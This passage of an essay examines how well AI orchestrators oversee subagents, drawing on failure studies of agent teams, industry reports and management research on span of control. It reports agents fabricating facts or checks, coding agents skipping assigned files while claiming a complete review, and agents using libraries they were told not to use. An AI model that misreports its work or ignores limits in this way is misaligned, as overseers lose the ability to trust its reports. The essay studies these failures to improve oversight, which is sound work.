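Within their budget, Wang and colleagues completed 96 of the 203 traces. One of those runs had reached the right answer, which left 95 failures. The fault usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through. In 40 runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 25, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never carried out. Some agents gave a tool a placeholder like "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real key, and the tool reported success anyway.

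In ten runs, the manager caused the fault by giving its team a garbled or different task, so the agents never received the real question. A manager that checks reports against the task it assigned may find nothing wrong.

Contrary evidence appeared in 68 runs (72%), 32 of which already contained it when the fault began. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 60 (88%), they had it but did not use it.

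That leaves at most one run in which the evidence reached no agent. Agents therefore seem to fail more often at noticing and responding to evidence than at receiving it. But the count includes evidence that only a subagent saw. In the due-diligence experiment, workers often read both conflicting values without passing both to the lead. Under this protocol, that would count as a failure to use available evidence, even though the orchestrator never received both values.

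Deviations were flagged in 29 runs (31%). The agent at fault or its orchestrator flagged them in 17 of these runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three. In 14 other runs, an agent only expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", and nobody followed up. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. Four responses removed part of the fault, and none removed all of it.

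Deviations were flagged most often in Magentic-One, whose orchestrator keeps a ledger of the team's progress. They were flagged in 12 of its 29 runs (41%), compared with 15 of 59 (25%) for CaptainAgent teams. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the ledger, which records when the team is stuck in a loop. They do not count the ledger's own flags separately, so it flagged deviations in at most 41% of runs.

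A loop alert also gives little information about what caused the loop. In the run with Alex Turner, a ledger might have recorded dozens of identical status reports but not that the message had gone to the wrong person. The orchestrator would have known that it needed a new plan but not which belief to drop. The failed responses in Magentic-One fit this pattern, since the new plans still relied on the false belief.

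### Why 88% is not a miss rate

No response removed the fault, largely because of how the protocol selected faults. Claude had to pick a fault whose effects carried through to the final failure, which would rarely be true of one that an agent had fully repaired. Agents did repair other faults in these runs. In 11 of the 88 annotated Who&When runs, human experts had blamed an earlier step than Claude did, and in most of those 11, the agents had corrected the earlier error before a different one caused the run to fail.

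Studying only failures distorts the 88% in the same way. Suppose that 1,000 runs each contain a fault and some evidence against it. Whether orchestrators use the evidence to rescue 900 of those runs or only 100, the runs that fail will all be ones in which nobody used it. The share of failed runs with unused evidence therefore cannot show how often orchestrators overlook evidence across all runs.

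Also, 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs ended before the orchestrator could respond, because the model provider's content filter blocked one of its requests. The surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The blocked request was the one that updates the progress ledger, so the runs crashed while the orchestrator was checking on its team, and what it would have done next is unknown.

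The annotations are uncertain. Claude rated its own confidence as high for 38 records, medium for 55 and low for two. The main outside check compares the step where Claude thought the fault began with the step that human experts had marked as decisive. The two were within one step in 59% of the Who&When runs (66% of the short CaptainAgent runs and 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs). Some of this agreement is due to chance, because two steps picked at random from a nine-step run fall that close together 31% of the time. The two labels are also defined differently, so some disagreement is legitimate. Claude also knew that it was reading records of failures, which made contradictions easier for it to find than they were for the agents at the time.

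The study provides almost no evidence about scale. Wang and colleagues left out seven traces longer than 200,000 characters, including six of the 19 from MAD, on the grounds that "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". At about four characters per token, the cut-off is roughly 50,000 tokens, a twentieth of the context window of a current leading model. Context load would matter most in the longest traces. The number of agents hardly varied either, since no run in Who&When had more than five. The study is good evidence that agents can have the facts that contradict an error and not use them, but it cannot show whether this happens more often with twenty subagents than with four.

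### Sorting failures by symptom

An older and more widely used way to study failed runs is to label their symptoms. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators and produced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes. Some concern how the system or task was set up, others concern misalignment between agents, and three concern verification: stopping too early, checking too little and checking wrongly.

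The collection has since grown to 1,642 traces, but Wang and colleagues point out that a language model labelled them. The human annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but this was measured on only 15 traces.

Wang and colleagues also had Claude apply the MAST labels to their 95 runs. Claude applied "no or incomplete verification" and "incorrect verification" to 44 runs each. It applied "ignored other agent's input" to fewer than five, although in 60 runs an agent had evidence that it did not use. Perhaps much of that evidence came from tools rather than other agents, but the low count still does not show that agents were reading carefully.

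The labels also group checks that failed for different reasons. Of the 44 cases of incorrect verification, 16 were caused by wrong decisions, 16 by fabrications, six by corrupted handoffs, four by misread observations and two by defective briefs. A verifier has to check where a claim came from to catch a fabrication, but has to compare the assignment with the user's original request to catch a corrupted handoff.

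*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* makes finer distinctions than MAST for agents that each have their own context, as subagents usually do. It separates failing to re-check a result from relying on corroboration that nobody checked, whereas MAST puts both under "no or incomplete verification". Some MAST failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, require a shared process and so do not occur between separate contexts.

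Labelling successful runs as well as failed ones gives a fairer picture of how much bad checking matters. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) did this for its own agents, using three models. Incorrect verification was much more common in the failures:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
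| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The labels may exaggerate the gap, because when a run ends in a wrong answer, an agent has usually accepted something false. The last column shows that half of the successful runs with GPT-OSS-120B also included a faulty check, so a team can often succeed despite poor verification.

### Finding the agent at fault

The experts who labelled Who&When had to name one responsible agent and one decisive step in each run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, the earliest counts. The three experts spent 84 hours on the 184 runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

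The researchers then tested whether language models could do the same job. GPT-4o either read a whole log at once or went through it step by step until it found a mistake. These are its results on the Magentic-One logs:

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |

A model that read the whole log could compare the agents and was better at identifying which one had gone wrong, but it was no better than chance at finding the step where the error happened. Accuracy fell as logs grew, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps the models almost never found the exact step. Some of that decline is expected, because a random guess is right 10% of the time with ten steps and less than 1% of the time with 110.

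Assigning blame after a failure is easier than oversight in that the failure is already established and the model's only task is to find the cause. But it also requires identifying the exact step, which an orchestrator doesn't need to do to raise a useful alarm. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues accepted answers within five steps of the right one, the method in which the model read the whole log succeeded 43.1% of the time.

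The content-filter crashes affect these scores too. Across Who&When, 25 Magentic-One runs ended with an answer from the surrounding software. In 21 of them, human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web surfer. The blamed agent may well have made an earlier mistake, but correcting it might not have prevented the crash.

Later tests use newer models and longer runs, with similar results. Wang and colleagues describe TRAVERSE, a collection of 2,518 traces with human annotations. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in less than a third of these runs. In another collection, LongRCA, the root cause lay a median of 48 steps before the end of the run, and the strongest method found the exact step 13.2% of the time. Even these low scores may overstate the models' ability, since an audit of such tests found that simple programs could match GPT-4.1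 by using surface cues in the traces.

Two other studies that Wang and colleagues survey are closer to an orchestrator's situation. In one, researchers planted faults in agents' tools. The agents reported the fault in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 59% when it returned a wrong but plausible value. In the other, coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap, so more than half of all runs ended with a report that did not disclose the skipped files. An orchestrator reading such a report could not detect the gap unless it compared the report with the list of files.

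A team's structure also affects whether it can repair a fault. Across 29,000 runs in which researchers corrupted messages between agents, 21% of the failures gave no immediate signal. Flat teams still completed 53% of their tasks, while hierarchical teams and chains completed about 3%. Correct information could reach the flat teams by other routes, which an orchestrator lacks if it receives each fact from only one subagent.

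### One engineer and four subagents

Garg's rule of two to four subagents at a time came from a single programming session. Garg found that the session had become hard to follow, stopped the work and asked the orchestrator to criticize its delegation decisions. Three subagents had finished in about 12, seven and five and a half minutes, so running them in parallel had saved roughly half the time. The orchestrator concluded that its status checks, which had pulled whole transcripts into its context, had been more wasteful than all the duplicated work of the four subagents.

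That ranking came from the orchestrator itself. Garg had no token count for each call and treats only the transcripts and the running times as established. He also didn't measure whether the orchestrator's judgement got worse after the transcripts arrived. The orchestrator described the problem only after Garg asked about it, and it had itself suggested the check that caused the problem.

The limit of four is mainly a rule about dividing work. Two of the subagents worked on the same part of the program, and each had to learn the same design before starting. Merging their tasks would have avoided the duplication. The session provides no evidence that an orchestrator would miss faults with five subagents that it would catch with four.

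Garg had given the orchestrator written guidance on coding and assumed that its subagents would follow it, but he found in a later session that they received it only if the orchestrator passed it on. He considered approving every batch of subagents himself but decided against it, partly because he expected to start approving them automatically.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic also limited the number of subagents to avoid wasted effort. Early versions of its research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, and the agents distracted one another with updates. The company then told the lead agent to use one agent for simple facts, two to four for direct comparisons and more than ten only for complex research.

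On Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent with subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent running the same model as the lead. The gain may come from processing more text rather than from better oversight. Anthropic's single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp results, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

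A lead agent can miss a fault that its subagents share. In one reported case, the early agents consistently preferred content farms, which are sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search results, over better sources such as academic papers. Human testers noticed the pattern, and Anthropic added guidance on source quality. Comparing the agents' reports would have given the lead agent little reason to suspect the bias, and adding more subagents of the same kind would not have helped.

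### Hundreds of agents at Cursor

Cursor, which makes AI programming software, began with teams of agents that had no orchestrator. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents of equal status claimed tasks through a shared file, which they had to lock while using it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. They also avoided difficult tasks because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

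The company then separated the roles. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers ran at once, and in about a week they wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser.

The sequel, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, gives the clearest account from practice of an orchestrator that could not handle its role. Lin reports that, between these designs and the final one, Cursor tried a single lead agent, called the executor, which planned the work and ran continuously. It began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself, merge their changes badly and declare the project finished too early.

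Lin blames the number of jobs the executor had. It had to plan, explore, research, assign tasks, check on workers, review code, edit it, merge the results and decide when to stop. Cursor did not test whether the same agent would have coped with fewer workers, or with the same number of workers and fewer jobs. The diagnosis is plausible, but the engineers who made it were changing the design as they went.

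In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. When its area is too large, it creates subplanners for parts of it, and these can create subplanners of their own. Each worker has its own copy of the code and sends one report to the planner that requested the task. Besides the result, the report includes concerns, findings and any departures from the plan. A planner's context therefore contains reports from its own workers and subplanners, while the details of the work stay with the agents below it.

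Cursor also removed the integrator, an agent responsible for quality control across the project, which had become a bottleneck with hundreds of workers. The company decided to accept a small number of errors in the code at any time. According to Lin, other agents soon fixed them and the error rate stayed steady. But software tools can detect the errors he describes, such as typing mistakes and mismatched interfaces, when they build the program. The posts give no rate for errors that don't stop the program from running.

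Some departures from the task did persist. Cursor had told the agents to build the browser from scratch, but they used code libraries for parts they could have written. A person, not a planner, noticed this and listed the forbidden libraries in the instructions for a later run. Lin says the original instructions should have been more explicit.

### When planners do not see each other's work

Dividing oversight among planners creates faults that no planner can see alone. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) describes one called "split-brain design", in which two planners unknowingly build the same thing in different ways. Each planner's reports can look correct, because the problem appears only when someone compares the two branches.

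Cursor tested a redesigned system by having it rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. In the new system, planners had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches decided the same question. Agents recorded decisions in shared documents, a neutral agent resolved clashes between edits, and several kinds of reviewer examined the work. Cursor gave the old and new systems the same models and amount of time.

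With Grok 4.5 in every role, the differences were large:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Clashes between edits | More than 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Clashes in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

In the old system, 1,173 agents had worked on the worst file. With a different pair of models, Fable 5 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, both systems eventually passed every test and so had the same final score, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

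The comparison shows that the design of a team can matter a great deal when the models stay the same. But Cursor changed many things at once, so we cannot tell which of them mattered. Lin suspects the reviewers did much to keep quality up, but the experiment did not measure how often a planner noticed a fault in a worker's report.

### Does Cursor contradict a rule of four?

Cursor's total agent count is far higher than Garg's, but no single agent supervised all of Cursor's agents. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, with about 300 on each machine. Each machine ran its own team on its own part of the browser, so there were around seven teams.

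A screenshot in Willison's article shows one of these teams after 46 hours, with nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 completed. That is about 12 running tasks per planner, three times Garg's upper figure. On average, each planner would have received about 26 reports, or one every hour and three quarters. At 1,500 tokens each, as in the example of the company accounts, the reports would total only 39,000 tokens per planner.

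These are averages from one moment. The screenshot does not show which planner had requested which task, so one planner may have had far more than 12. Some planners probably started later, so the earlier ones would have received more than 26 reports. But the figures show that a team of hundreds can have fairly small spans of control.

The two numbers also come from different kinds of work. Garg's subagents worked on one program in a single session, two of them on the same part of it, and three finished within seven minutes of one another. Cursor's planners tried to give workers separate tasks, and reports arrived over days. Planners also did not have to examine every change, because workers pushed their own changes and the software exposed many of the errors. Twelve may have been manageable because each planner had less to oversee.

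Reports on other large teams contain even less information about spans. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that 64 copies of a model rewrote most of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in 11 days, but does not describe how the copies were organized. A rewrite is also easier to check than most work, because engineers can compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's.

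Such teams remain unusual. The Decoder also cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of production agents completed at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% completed fewer than five. In those systems, a person would often see the work before an orchestrator had received many reports.

During the browser project, Lin and colleagues logged every message, action and command output with timestamps so that they could replay whole sessions. Cursor may therefore already have the data to group planners by the number of reports each had received and count the faulty reports each accepted. The published posts include commits, clashes, costs and test scores, but not that count.

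## Research on how many people one manager can supervise

Management writers were asking how many subordinates one person can supervise long before AI orchestrators existed. They proposed limits, modelled hierarchies mathematically and compared organizations with wide and narrow spans of control. Like the experiments with agent teams, most of the field studies measure how well the work turned out rather than how many faults the manager noticed. The theory may be more useful here because some of it concerns how tasks depend on one another, which matters for any supervisor, human or AI.

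### Counting relationships

The best-known calculation comes from V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris. Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted his 1933 paper in *Papers on the Science of Administration*. Graicunas argued that supervisors underestimate their burden because they count only their subordinates. They must also track how the subordinates get along with one another and how each behaves when others are present.

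Suppose a supervisor has three subordinates, Ann, Ben and Carla. Graicunas's method gives 18 relationships:

- **Direct single relationships (3):** the supervisor deals with each subordinate alone.
- **Cross relationships (6):** each subordinate has an attitude to each of the other two. Ann's view of Ben and Ben's view of Ann count separately.
- **Direct group relationships (9):** the supervisor deals with one subordinate while others are present. Ann may behave differently in front of Ben, in front of Carla and in front of both, and the same goes for the other two.

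With *n* subordinates, there are *n* single relationships and *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships. Each subordinate has *n* − 1 colleagues, who can form 2^(*n* − 1) − 1 different groups, so there are *n*(2^(*n* − 1) − 1) group relationships. The total is

*n*(2^(*n* − 1) + *n* − 1).

| Subordinates | Single | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
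| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates, and probably only four. He assumed, rather than derived from his formula, that one person can watch no more than 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers for four subordinates. He also cited the experience of armies and the psychological claim that most people can hold only about six digits in mind at once.

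Lyndall Urwick, a British management consultant, helped Graicunas formulate the paper, according to *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* (Nickols, 2011). Urwick later turned the limit into a rule that a superior can directly supervise five or, at most, six subordinates whose work interlocks. Graicunas also made an exception for routine work and for subordinates whose tasks are unconnected. In the First World War, for example, the general commanding a British infantry division had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another.

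One objection to the count is that most of these relationships never need the supervisor's attention. With five subordinates, 75 of the 100 relationships are group situations, many of which will never arise. By this count, a foreman with 50 workers would have about 28 quadrillion relationships to watch, yet factories have run with 50 workers per foreman. The total also depends on how relationships are counted. If each pair and each group counts only once, five subordinates produce 41 relationships instead of 100.

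For an orchestrator, the group relationships largely disappear, because subagents with separate contexts don't know who else is "present". The orchestrator may still need to compare pairs of reports, and five subagents produce 10 pairs. Some of these pairs hardly matter. In the company accounts example, supplier payments have to agree with the bank statements, but payroll has little to do with loans and equipment. A supervisor who knows which pairs matter can ignore the rest, but one who guesses wrong may miss a problem. The bookkeeper's fraud linked payroll with supplier payments, a pair that a busy supervisor might well have skipped.

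### The cost of extra layers

Limiting how many people each manager supervises makes hierarchies taller. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) argued that management principles, like proverbs, often come in contradictory pairs. One principle is to keep spans narrow, and an equally plausible one is to have as few levels as possible between a problem and the person who decides on it.

Simon illustrated the conflict with two proposals for a small health department. The first starts from a department where all eleven employees report to the health officer, who is overloaded with details. It puts a medical officer, a chief inspector and a head nurse in charge of parts of the work. The second starts from a department that already has this extra level. To reduce the delays and repeated reviews attributed to that level, it abolishes the posts of chief inspector and head nurse, leaving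 nine people reporting to the health officer. Both proposals sound sensible, and the principle of narrow spans does not help in choosing between them.

The delays arise because a matter involving two employees has to go up to a superior they share and then back down. Suppose an organization has 64 workers. If every manager has eight subordinates, there are two levels of management, and a matter involving two randomly chosen workers has to go up 1.9 levels on average. If every manager has four, there are three levels and the average is 2.7. The two halves of the bookkeeper's fraud would likewise have to reach a shared superior before anyone could compare them.

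Simon accepted that control weakens when a manager has too many subordinates, so the best span lies somewhere between the extremes. But he pointed out that advocates of narrow spans had suggested three, five and even eleven subordinates without explaining how they chose those numbers. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* later calculated the best spans by weighing managers' wages against the time decisions take. In general, spans should widen towards the bottom of the hierarchy, where most of the managers are. If wages don't matter, the best span is the same at every level. The paper finds some support for this in businesses, whose spans widen towards the bottom, and armies, where cost is secondary and spans are more uniform.

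### Control lost at each layer

Simon's argument in that paper was about delay and red tape. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) described a second problem, which is that each layer carries out only part of what the layer above intended. If a fraction *α* of the intent survives each step, *α*^*L* survives *L* steps.

The table compares three ways to organize 64 workers when *α* is 0.9:

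| Span of control | Steps from top to worker | Managers needed | Share of the top manager's intentions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 81% |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 73% |
| 2 | 6 | 63 | 53% |

Williamson used this loss to explain why firms stop growing. With a span of *s*, adding a layer multiplies the number of workers by *s* but their useful output by only *αs*. Output per worker therefore falls with each added layer, until it no longer covers the cost of the workers and their managers.

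The flat organization does better in the table because *α* is the same in every row. In practice, a manager with eight subordinates has less time for each than a manager with four. If doubling the span from four to eight lowers *α* from 90% to below about 85%, the flat organization loses its advantage, since 0.85 × 0.85 is roughly equal to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9. The choice between a flat and a deep organization therefore depends on how quickly supervision gets worse as the span grows, which nobody has measured for orchestrators.

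Oversight can lose information in both directions. For example, an instruction to look for fraud has to reach the worker, and the evidence has to get back to the manager. If each step passes on 90% of instructions and 90% of evidence, both get through 66% of the time in the hierarchy with spans of eight and 53% of the time in the one with spans of four.

Calvo and colleagues showed that loss of control may limit a firm's size, but only if employees know when someone is monitoring them. Their argument concerns workers who might slack off, so it does not address honest mistakes or misunderstood instructions.

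Managers can check results (output control) or watch how people work (behaviour control). *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* compared the two using 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments. Output control passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, but behaviour control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next and seemed to depend on local conditions.

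The questionnaires measured how managers exercised control, not whether they caught mistakes, but the result still suggests that a single value of *α* is too simple. A target such as "match every payment to an invoice" may reach the bottom of a hierarchy intact even when the intended standard of care is lost along the way. This matters for agents because some of their faults, such as reporting a check that never took place, leave the output looking normal.

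### Management by exception

Managers can supervise far more people if they deal only with problems that their subordinates cannot solve. Luis Garicano built a mathematical model of this arrangement in 2000, and *Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* describes a later version. In the model, workers solve the production problems they know how to solve and take the rest to a manager in the next layer, who solves some and passes the others up. Higher layers therefore specialize in rarer or harder problems.

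In a simple version, each worker meets one problem a day and can solve a share *q* of them, and a manager can answer *m* questions a day. The largest span is then

*m*/(1 − *q*).

A manager who spends half an hour on each question can answer 16 in an eight-hour day. If each worker meets one problem a day and workers solve 90% of their problems themselves, one manager can serve 160 workers. If they solve 95%, one manager can serve 320. The limit depends on the workers' knowledge and the manager's speed, so there is no reason to expect one best span for all kinds of work.

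The arrangement has a crucial premise: workers must know when they have failed. In Garicano's model, a worker either solves a problem or asks for help, and never hands in a wrong solution in the belief that it is right. Suppose instead that workers recognize only some of their failures. With *q* still at 90%, the numbers per day are:

| Share of failures that workers recognize | Workers one manager can serve | Failures passed up | Failures that nobody reports |
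|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 160 | 16 | 0 |
| 50% | 320 | 16 | 16 |
| 25% | 640 | 16 | 48 |

The manager is equally busy in every row. Workers who are worse at recognizing failure ask fewer questions, so the manager appears able to supervise more of them. Anyone who judged the manager's capacity by the queue of questions would recommend the largest span in the case where most failures go unnoticed.

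AI agents only partly meet the premise. In the studies Wang and colleagues surveyed, agents often failed to report a tool's wrong but plausible output, and coding agents often skipped files without saying so. But agents' doubts contain useful information, as Xia and colleagues showed by excluding doubtful runs from a vote.

An orchestrator that waits for subagents to raise problems can therefore use their doubts to decide what to check, but it can't assume that a report that raises no doubts is sound. Cursor's worker reports, which list concerns and departures from the plan, have the same limitation.

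### Spans in factories and schools

Field studies show that real spans vary far more than Urwick's rule allows. Joan Woodward studied British industrial firms in the mid-twentieth century. *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) reports that the chief executives in her study had a median of six direct subordinates and as many as 12. First-line supervisors in mass production averaged 50, and some had 90.

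*V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) argues that mass production meets the conditions for an exception to the rule at the lowest level of supervision, where many workers do similar, repetitive jobs and supervisors can control the work using each worker's output figures. It adds that senior workers often act as unofficial leaders, so the foreman on the organization chart may not be the only person supervising.

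Woodward also found that the successful firms within each group had similar spans. This suggested that a firm should do best when its span is close to the average for its type of production. Meier and Bohte tested the idea on 678 Texas school districts from 1994 to 1997. The average district had 13.8 teachers for each school administrator, but the figure ranged from 3 to 30.5. The layer above averaged only 2.4 school administrators for each central office administrator.

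The results contradicted Woodward's hypothesis. After adjusting for pupils' poverty and ethnicity, teachers' pay and experience, class size and spending, the researchers found that districts further from the expected span had slightly higher test scores. Wider spans were also associated with higher scores at both levels, but the relationship was weak. An extra 3.3 teachers per administrator (one standard deviation) was associated with average test scores about 0.36 points higher, while the statistical model's typical error was 6.9 points.

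Good results may also lead to wide spans, rather than the reverse, because a district with few problems may need fewer administrators. Most districts appear in the data four times, once for each year, and the analysis treats these as separate cases, which probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

Meier and Bohte's analysis of what determines spans is more relevant to Urwick's condition. Districts with more varied staff roles or higher teacher turnover had fewer teachers per administrator, but districts with more varied teaching programmes had more. Meier and Bohte suggest that specialist teachers handled the variety of programmes themselves and so needed less supervision. Variety in the work may therefore burden a supervisor only when subordinates cannot handle it themselves.

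### Spans and errors

Studies of safety come closer to oversight because they count harm that a supervisor might have prevented. The largest concerns anaesthesiologists, who in American hospitals often supervise several operations at once while other staff stay with each patient. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) examined records of 578,815 patients at 23 hospitals from 2010 to 2017. The researchers matched similar operations and compared patients according to how many operations their anaesthesiologist was covering:

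| Operations covered at once | Patients who died or had a major complication |
|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% |

About seven more patients in every thousand died or had a major complication in the last row than in the first. This pattern is consistent with supervisors becoming overloaded when they oversee only three or four operations at once. But hospitals did not assign the workloads at random, and matching cannot remove differences that the records do not show. For example, nurses and surgeons may also be short of time on days when anaesthesiologists cover four operations. Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledges in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload* that others need to replicate the finding.

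The study also cannot show why the extra harm occurred. An anaesthesiologist might have overlooked a warning sign, which would be a failure to detect an anomaly. Or they might have noticed it but been busy in another room, which would resemble the shortage of managers' time in Garicano's model.

Evidence from industry is weaker. *Empowerment, span of control, and safety performance in work teams* (Hechanova-Alampay and Beehr, 2001) studied 24 workgroups with 531 employees at a chemical company that had recently cut its workforce. Accidents and reported unsafe behaviour were more common in groups with wider spans and less common in groups with more empowerment, meaning more authority over their own work. When both factors were analysed together, only empowerment independently predicted safety, though a small independent effect of span would have been hard to detect with just 24 groups.

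*Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* reports a field experiment in which a programme of collaboration between managers and workers increased safety training and reduced the number and severity of accidents. The programme worked better in firms where supervisors had fewer subordinates. The experiment shows that the programme caused the improvement, but it did not change how many subordinates each supervisor had. Firms whose supervisors had fewer subordinates may have differed in other ways that made the programme more effective.

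### What large surveys measure

Recent surveys cover many more teams but measure oversight less directly. Harter's *Span of Control* reports data from the polling company Gallup showing that the average American manager had 10.9 direct reports in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025. Very large teams raise this average. The median is five or six, and 13% of managers have 25 or more direct reports.

Gallup also analysed 92,252 teams in 104 organizations. Among teams of up to 19 people, those with more engaged employees were more productive and lost fewer staff. Among larger teams, this relationship varied by industry. The analysis examined how engagement relates to performance in teams of different sizes, so it does not identify a team size at which performance declines.

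Feedback seemed to matter more to employees' engagement than team size. In seven surveys with 44,025 responses, about 70% of employees who strongly agreed that they had recently received meaningful feedback were engaged, whatever the size of their team, compared with about 25% of the others. Because employees reported both their own engagement and the quality of the feedback, enthusiasm for the job could have improved their opinion of the feedback. None of these surveys counted the mistakes that managers caught or missed.

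Gallup found that 97% of managers also do some work of their own, which takes up a median of 40% of their time. Managers who exceed that share are less engaged, and their engagement falls further as their teams grow. Cursor's executor agent, which performed badly, similarly had many jobs besides supervising. A manager's engagement isn't comparable to an agent's errors, but in both cases much of the workload isn't reflected in the number of subordinates.

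### How orchestrators differ from managers

A manager's subordinates have different training and habits, so one often notices what another has missed, but subagents are frequently copies of one model. If five people each have a 10% chance of misreading a tax rule, independently of one another, all five will misread it in one job out of 100,000. If five copies have the same 10% error rate but share half their errors, in the sense used in Liu and colleagues' model, all five will misread it in about one job out of 20. Their reports will then agree, so comparing them will not reveal the error. The orchestrator may make the same error if it runs on the same model.

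Copies are also easier to supervise because their roles differ only as much as their assignments do. By the logic of the school study, this should allow wider spans. But although uniformity makes the reports easier to understand, it doesn't help the orchestrator find what is wrong with them.

Reading speed changes the limit more clearly. A 1,500-token report is about 1,100 words, which takes a person four or five minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Twenty such reports take about an hour and a half, while a language model can process them all at once. Limits that depend on the hours in a manager's working day, including the 160 workers in the example above, therefore do not apply to an orchestrator. Its accuracy may still fall as its context grows, as the small model's did in the ledger experiment.

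Software can also clear an orchestrator's context before each new report, whereas a manager who is tired from earlier reports has to read the next one tired. But a manager remembers that one employee tends to round figures up and that another never asks for help. Clearing the context erases this kind of knowledge, along with earlier reports that the new one might contradict, unless the software stores them elsewhere.

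Copying an orchestrator also costs much less than hiring another manager. Meier and Bohte calculate that an organization with 600 workers needs 202 supervisors if the span is four and 150 if it is five. Saving 52 salaries is a good reason for a company to prefer the wider span. In the company accounts example, each orchestrator starts with about 9,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and plans. Adding 52 orchestrators would therefore add about 470,000 tokens, or about 2% of the 24 million tokens in the traces of 600 subagents.

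When supervisors cost this little, saving money on them is a poor reason to widen the span. The main drawback of a narrow span is then the extra layers that Simon and Williamson described. The choice of span depends on whether oversight suffers more when the orchestrator reads too many reports or when it reads reports that have passed through another agent.

Finally, managers and orchestrators differ in what they can see. A foreman can walk along the production line, count the finished parts and hear from customers when something breaks. An orchestrator usually sees what its subagents write. It could open their traces, which would give it a more complete record than most managers have of their employees' work, but reading them would make its context much larger. Woodward's supervisors could have 50 subordinates partly because they did not have to rely on 50 written accounts. For software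 agents, the closest equivalent to inspecting the production line is a program that builds and tests their code, as at Cursor.

### Which findings survive

None of the proposed numbers transfers to AI agents. Graicunas assumed his limit of four, the spans of 50 came from factory work with visible output, and the danger of overseeing three or four operations may arise because an anaesthesiologist can be in only one room at a time. Gallup's engagement results do not transfer either, because they concern how people feel about their jobs.

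Urwick's condition about interlocking work still applies, because whether work interlocks depends on the tasks. Any overseer, however fast it reads, has more to compare when its subagents' results must agree. If the tasks are separate and a program can check the output, the same orchestrator should be able to oversee many more subagents.

Designers can test whether Garicano's premise holds for their subagents by taking a random sample of reports in which subagents raised no concerns, reading the traces and counting the failures. If 400 such reports contained 20 failures, an orchestrator that responded only to concerns would miss about one failure in every 20 such reports. Adding subagents would increase the number of missed failures in proportion, even if the orchestrator handled every reported problem perfectly.

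## Experiments with people who supervise several machines

Robots and drones, like subagents and unlike employees, work alone until something goes wrong and then wait for an operator. Engineers have measured how many of these machines one person can run. Psychologists have studied why people miss rare faults and trust automation too much, and researchers have begun to look for the same weaknesses in language models.

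### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the person then needs to restore it. Each robot takes up a share *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*) of the person's time, so the fan-out is

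*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

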